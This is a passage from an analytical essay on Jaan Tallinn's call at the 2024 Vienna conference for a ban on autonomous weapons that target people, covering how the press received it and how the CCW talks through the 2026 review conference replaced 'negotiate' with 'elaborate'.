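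Armed forces have strong reasons to insist on control. A commander gains nothing from a weapon that ignores orders or fires on its own side, and military equipment usually goes through long testing. But a state that fears defeat may accept a poorly tested system. Tallis told the EuroDIG session that democracies take much more care over autonomous weapons than Russia or China. If he is right, the less careful side will pressure the others to hurry, which is close to what Tallinn fears.

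### What a weapons ban would change

An armed drone can follow a vehicle or recognise a human shape with a small program on a cheap chip. That program could not outwit people, and the drone does not need a frontier model, the term for the most capable general AI systems. If states banned such drones, the companies training frontier models could carry on as before.

Tallinn could reply that the same governments want both kinds of software, as the dispute over Claude showed. He could add that a state which gave up anti-personnel weapons would have some practice in refusing a military advantage from AI. This might help with later agreements. Meanwhile, the state could keep using frontier models for intelligence, planning and cyberattacks, and most of the rivalry would continue in those areas.

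His historical precedent is mixed too. In Vienna he said of leaving an arms race, "We have done it before, and we can do it again," and on Al Jazeera he gave biological weapons as an example. States agreed to ban them in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme until the country collapsed. Biological weapons were also hard to aim and could infect the army that used them, so most states lost little by giving them up, whereas AI is useful to an army in far more ways.

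Tallis's main objection was that an arms race is bad but losing one to an authoritarian regime would be worse. According to Computer Weekly, Aguirre told the Vienna conference that a treaty would not stop countries from developing defences against autonomous weapons, and both he and Tallinn said that states could start working on countermeasures immediately. This answers the fear of being defenceless, but not the fear that an enemy who cheats will attack with weapons that a law-abiding state has given up.

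Linking the two issues might also hurt the treaty. Delegates who suspect that a ban on killer drones is the first step against all advanced AI would have a new reason to oppose it. Civilian technology already complicates the negotiations. Kmentt told Tirone that classical arms control does not work here because the weapons are "a combination of dual-use technologies", which have civilian as well as military uses.

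Tallinn asked for little, which seems to have limited how much doubts about his wider fears could weaken his case. A government could support his ban while thinking his fears about AI far-fetched. The point that Article 36 traced from his keynote into the Chair's Summary was the targeting of people, which a treaty can prohibit without mentioning superintelligence. Computer Weekly's long report on the first day includes no argument from him about AI escaping human control.

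## How was the speech received, and what have states done since?

Tallinn asked governments to step out of an arms race, as he said they had done before, and to stop waiting for the CCW, which he called "completely paralysed" on the first day in Vienna. Most of the governments there already wanted a treaty. Journalists mostly ignored his wider argument about AI, and nobody seems to have published a direct criticism of the speech. By December 2026 states had agreed on a text to work from, but they had not begun to negotiate binding rules and had missed the 2026 deadline.

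### Had states done it before?

Tallinn cited the ban on biological weapons, a mixed precedent, and other speakers in Vienna cited other precedents. According to Computer Weekly, Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, praised earlier international efforts against nuclear weapons, cluster munitions and biological weapons. His praise is generous in the case of nuclear weapons, since none of the nine states that have them has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them.

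Landmines and cluster munitions suit Tallinn's case better, because states banned both after giving up on the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and they finished it within a year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which led to a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Even so, the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013.

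Both treaties have lost members since Tallinn spoke. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. That December, Latvia, Lithuania and Tallinn's own country, Estonia, left the mine treaty, and Finland and Poland followed within weeks. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. States can evidently give up a weapon that the great powers keep, but some will reverse that decision when a neighbour that kept the weapon becomes dangerous enough.

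### What reporters and campaigners took from him

The four main news reports each covered a different part of Tallinn's speech. Reuters, whose story Voice of Nigeria's *Austria Urges Global Action on AI Weapons* appears to reprint, reported what he said about the bald referee and the jaywalkers. Bloomberg, whose story Fortune carried, reported his line about Silicon Valley's incentives alongside the rising share prices of AI and defence companies. Ermert, writing for the German technology site Heise, reported his warning about speed and control. The Decoder gave him two sentences, on the existential threat and the ban.

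Reuters's coverage made Tallinn sound like a critic of faulty software, and Bloomberg's made him sound like a critic of the technology business. Only Heise and The Decoder hinted that he was worried about more than weapons, and neither explained why. Silicon UK, a trade publication, used only his examples of error. DailyAI ran longer excerpts, but they stopped at arms races and left out the loss of control of AI.

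Reporters may have left out the wider argument because Tallinn barely made it, at least in the passages that survive. They also had a better headline in Schallenberg's description of autonomous weapons as "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", and most of the coverage focused on that line.

Disarmament groups paid Tallinn less attention than the press did. Article 36 mentioned his emphasis on the targeting of people. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* quotes Schallenberg at length but does not mention Tallinn. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association's magazine, quoted Aguirre on the need for a treaty but did not mention Tallinn either.

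The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the speech persuaded anyone. Attendees were already familiar with the demand for a ban on weapons that target people. Governments that opposed a treaty had no reason to argue with a guest speaker who had no vote, and argued with Austria and its partners instead.

### What Austria put on record

The Chair's Summary, Austria's record of the conference, contains a sentence close to Tallinn's main point, but the two campaign groups quote it differently. Article 36 quotes it as calling the targeting of people "the most pressing ethical issue", while Stop Killer Robots quotes it as "a most pressing ethical issue". The first version ranks this above every other ethical problem with these weapons, while the second only places it among the gravest. A government that wanted to ban anti-personnel weapons before anything else would prefer the first, though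 both versions are about ethics and neither commits anyone to a ban.

Article 36 says Austria drew this part of the Summary from what speakers said, but the sentence did not necessarily come from Tallinn. Spoljaric asked the same conference for a ban on such weapons, and the ICRC had been recommending one since 2021. The Summary would probably have included the sentence even if Tallinn had not spoken.

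Tallinn's larger fear, of humans losing control of AI, had no visible influence. The passages that campaigners and reporters quote from the Summary concern human control "in the use of force", the dehumanising effect of killing at a distance, and the danger that governments will go to war more readily. The closest they come to his wider argument is a warning that machines reacting to each other could escalate a conflict. Austria's own submission to the Secretary-General, which is public in full, warns of humans "losing control over the use of force" and of an arms race in autonomous weapons, but does not mention humans losing control of AI itself.

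Austria went further than Tallinn by telling the Secretary-General that autonomous weapons were very likely to be used outside armed conflict, for example by the police. It argued that human rights law and criminal law should therefore apply as well as the laws of war. The reported parts of Tallinn's speech do not mention policing, although it is an obvious area where control might be given up "not just in conflicts".

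### Where to write the rules

Article 36 counted more than 110 states that had spoken in favour of a binding instrument by the time of the conference, though not all of them wanted to leave the CCW. Klare lists Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa among the governments that backed negotiations on a new treaty. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, Britain and the United States said the CCW was still the right place for the subject.

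Aguirre gave the fullest case for going to the General Assembly instead. He thought voluntary rules would do little to stop the weapons from spreading. The Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority even if a few states object. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and the Assembly passed the text by a vote within a week. But outvoted states can refuse to join. Russia never signed the arms trade treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

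Some governments also objected that nobody had defined the weapons. Britain had refused to adopt a definition, arguing that one would be "a gift to our adversaries". Aguirre called this an excuse and pointed out that the biological weapons treaty has no precise definitions either. He is right about the treaty, which bans germs and toxins held in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. But that test works because large quantities of an agent like anthrax have few peaceful uses, whereas a camera and a chip on a drone have many. A treaty on autonomous weapons therefore has to be more exact about what it forbids.

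Kmentt's doubts about applying classical arms control to dual-use technology point to a similar difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles, and an army can blow up its landmines in front of witnesses, but nobody can see from outside whether a drone's software is allowed to choose a target. This weakens Tallinn's precedents more than it weakens the case for a treaty. Kmentt still wanted binding rules, and told Nuclear Abolition, a disarmament news site, that Austria had called the conference to build momentum for them. He had bypassed the great powers before. Opinio Juris, an international law blog, introduces his remarks in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026) by calling him one of the architects of the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

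The voluntary rules that the United States and Britain preferred had the clear advantage of support from the world's largest military power. According to Ermert, the American delegation had told a recent CCW meeting that the United States already had fully autonomous weapons. A strict treaty might therefore have required it to give up weapons it was using. Austria described the American declaration to the Secretary-General as "complementary and valuable". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in Vienna that voluntary measures would not be enough.

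Russia's position was harder to work with, since it blocked negotiations in the only forum it accepted.

Nakamitsu named three obstacles to an agreement: the major military powers lacked the will to engage, they did not trust the multilateral talks, and states disagreed about definitions. Over the next two years, states made progress only on the definitions.

### Two years of preparation

In his 2024 report, Guterres repeated his call for states to conclude a treaty by 2026 and warned that "time is running out", as Stop Killer Robots noted that winter. In autumn 2024, 161 states voted for a second resolution on the subject, which became General Assembly resolution 79/62.

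It led to informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, explains that the organisers wanted to discuss more than the experts in Geneva had covered and to include countries that were not represented there. Acheson judged that the consultations achieved both aims. They did not give anyone a mandate to draft a treaty.

In 2023 the CCW's members told their expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which allowed it to draft the contents of a treaty without calling it one. The group's Dutch chair kept a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session in Geneva. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that this text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported it as a basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision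 Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The General Assembly encouraged the Geneva talks instead of taking them over. In the autumn of 2025 it asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In committee, 156 states voted in favour, down from 164 for the first resolution in 2023. The majority was still large, but it had shrunk twice in two years.

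The CCW itself was barely functioning. Its members finished their annual meeting that November in 31 minutes, by Reaching Critical Will's timing, and skipped the general debate. They did schedule two more sessions of the expert group for 2026, followed by a review conference from 16 to 20 November, where they could decide what to do with the group's work.

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026. Its chair later told a preparatory meeting that the members had adopted the final report by consensus, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. After twelve years of talks, the report included a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), AFP called the text a first step towards treaty talks.

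States weakened the report to reach agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes it as heavily watered down and blames both countries. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the text is too weak.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

At the November review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW's members negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold reports that a clear majority supported them and that a dozen states wanted to finish negotiating in one year. Ziegler (2026) writes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 states favoured binding negotiations.

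Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold gives the most detailed account of what followed, based partly on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. One suggested change would have limited the protocol mainly to clarifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

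A compromise proposed on Friday afternoon called the future agreement a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night the treaty's supporters conceded more, and the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", no longer promising that any of it would be binding.

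Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed. The members agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus and gave themselves until 2028.

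The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more for Tallinn's proposal than the loss of "negotiate", because the first phrase stood for the two-tier approach. Without it, diplomats could spend two years on an instrument that bans nothing, not even machines that choose human targets.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". That is reasonable, because the members had moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one. Nakamitsu also spoke of a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

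Accounts differ on how to divide the blame between Russia and the United States. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) named only Russia in its headline. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that campaigners blamed obstruction, mostly by Russia, and accused the United States of helping to block stronger language. According to Løvold, Russia raised the objections in the last hours, but both countries had already weakened the text. The outcome lets either country veto binding rules later.

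States therefore missed the 2026 target by a wide margin. The Associated Press describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations, but Guterres and Spoljaric had asked states in 2023 to complete a treaty by then. States have done neither, and Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

Tallinn exaggerated slightly when he called the CCW "completely paralysed". In the two and a half years after he spoke, its members produced a definition, a set of elements and a new mandate. But he and Aguirre correctly predicted that the members would not agree to bind themselves, which was the question he cared about.

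Tallinn does not seem to have commented on it. Tegmark responded for FLI, complaining that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". Any public statement Tallinn may have made on military AI since Vienna has attracted little notice. In New Delhi in 2026, he spoke about the race between AI companies.

Løvold concluded that states that want rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as Aguirre had urged in Vienna. They probably have the votes to start negotiations in the General Assembly. But many of the governments that supported its resolutions did so to encourage the work in Geneva, and the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028 before trying anything else.
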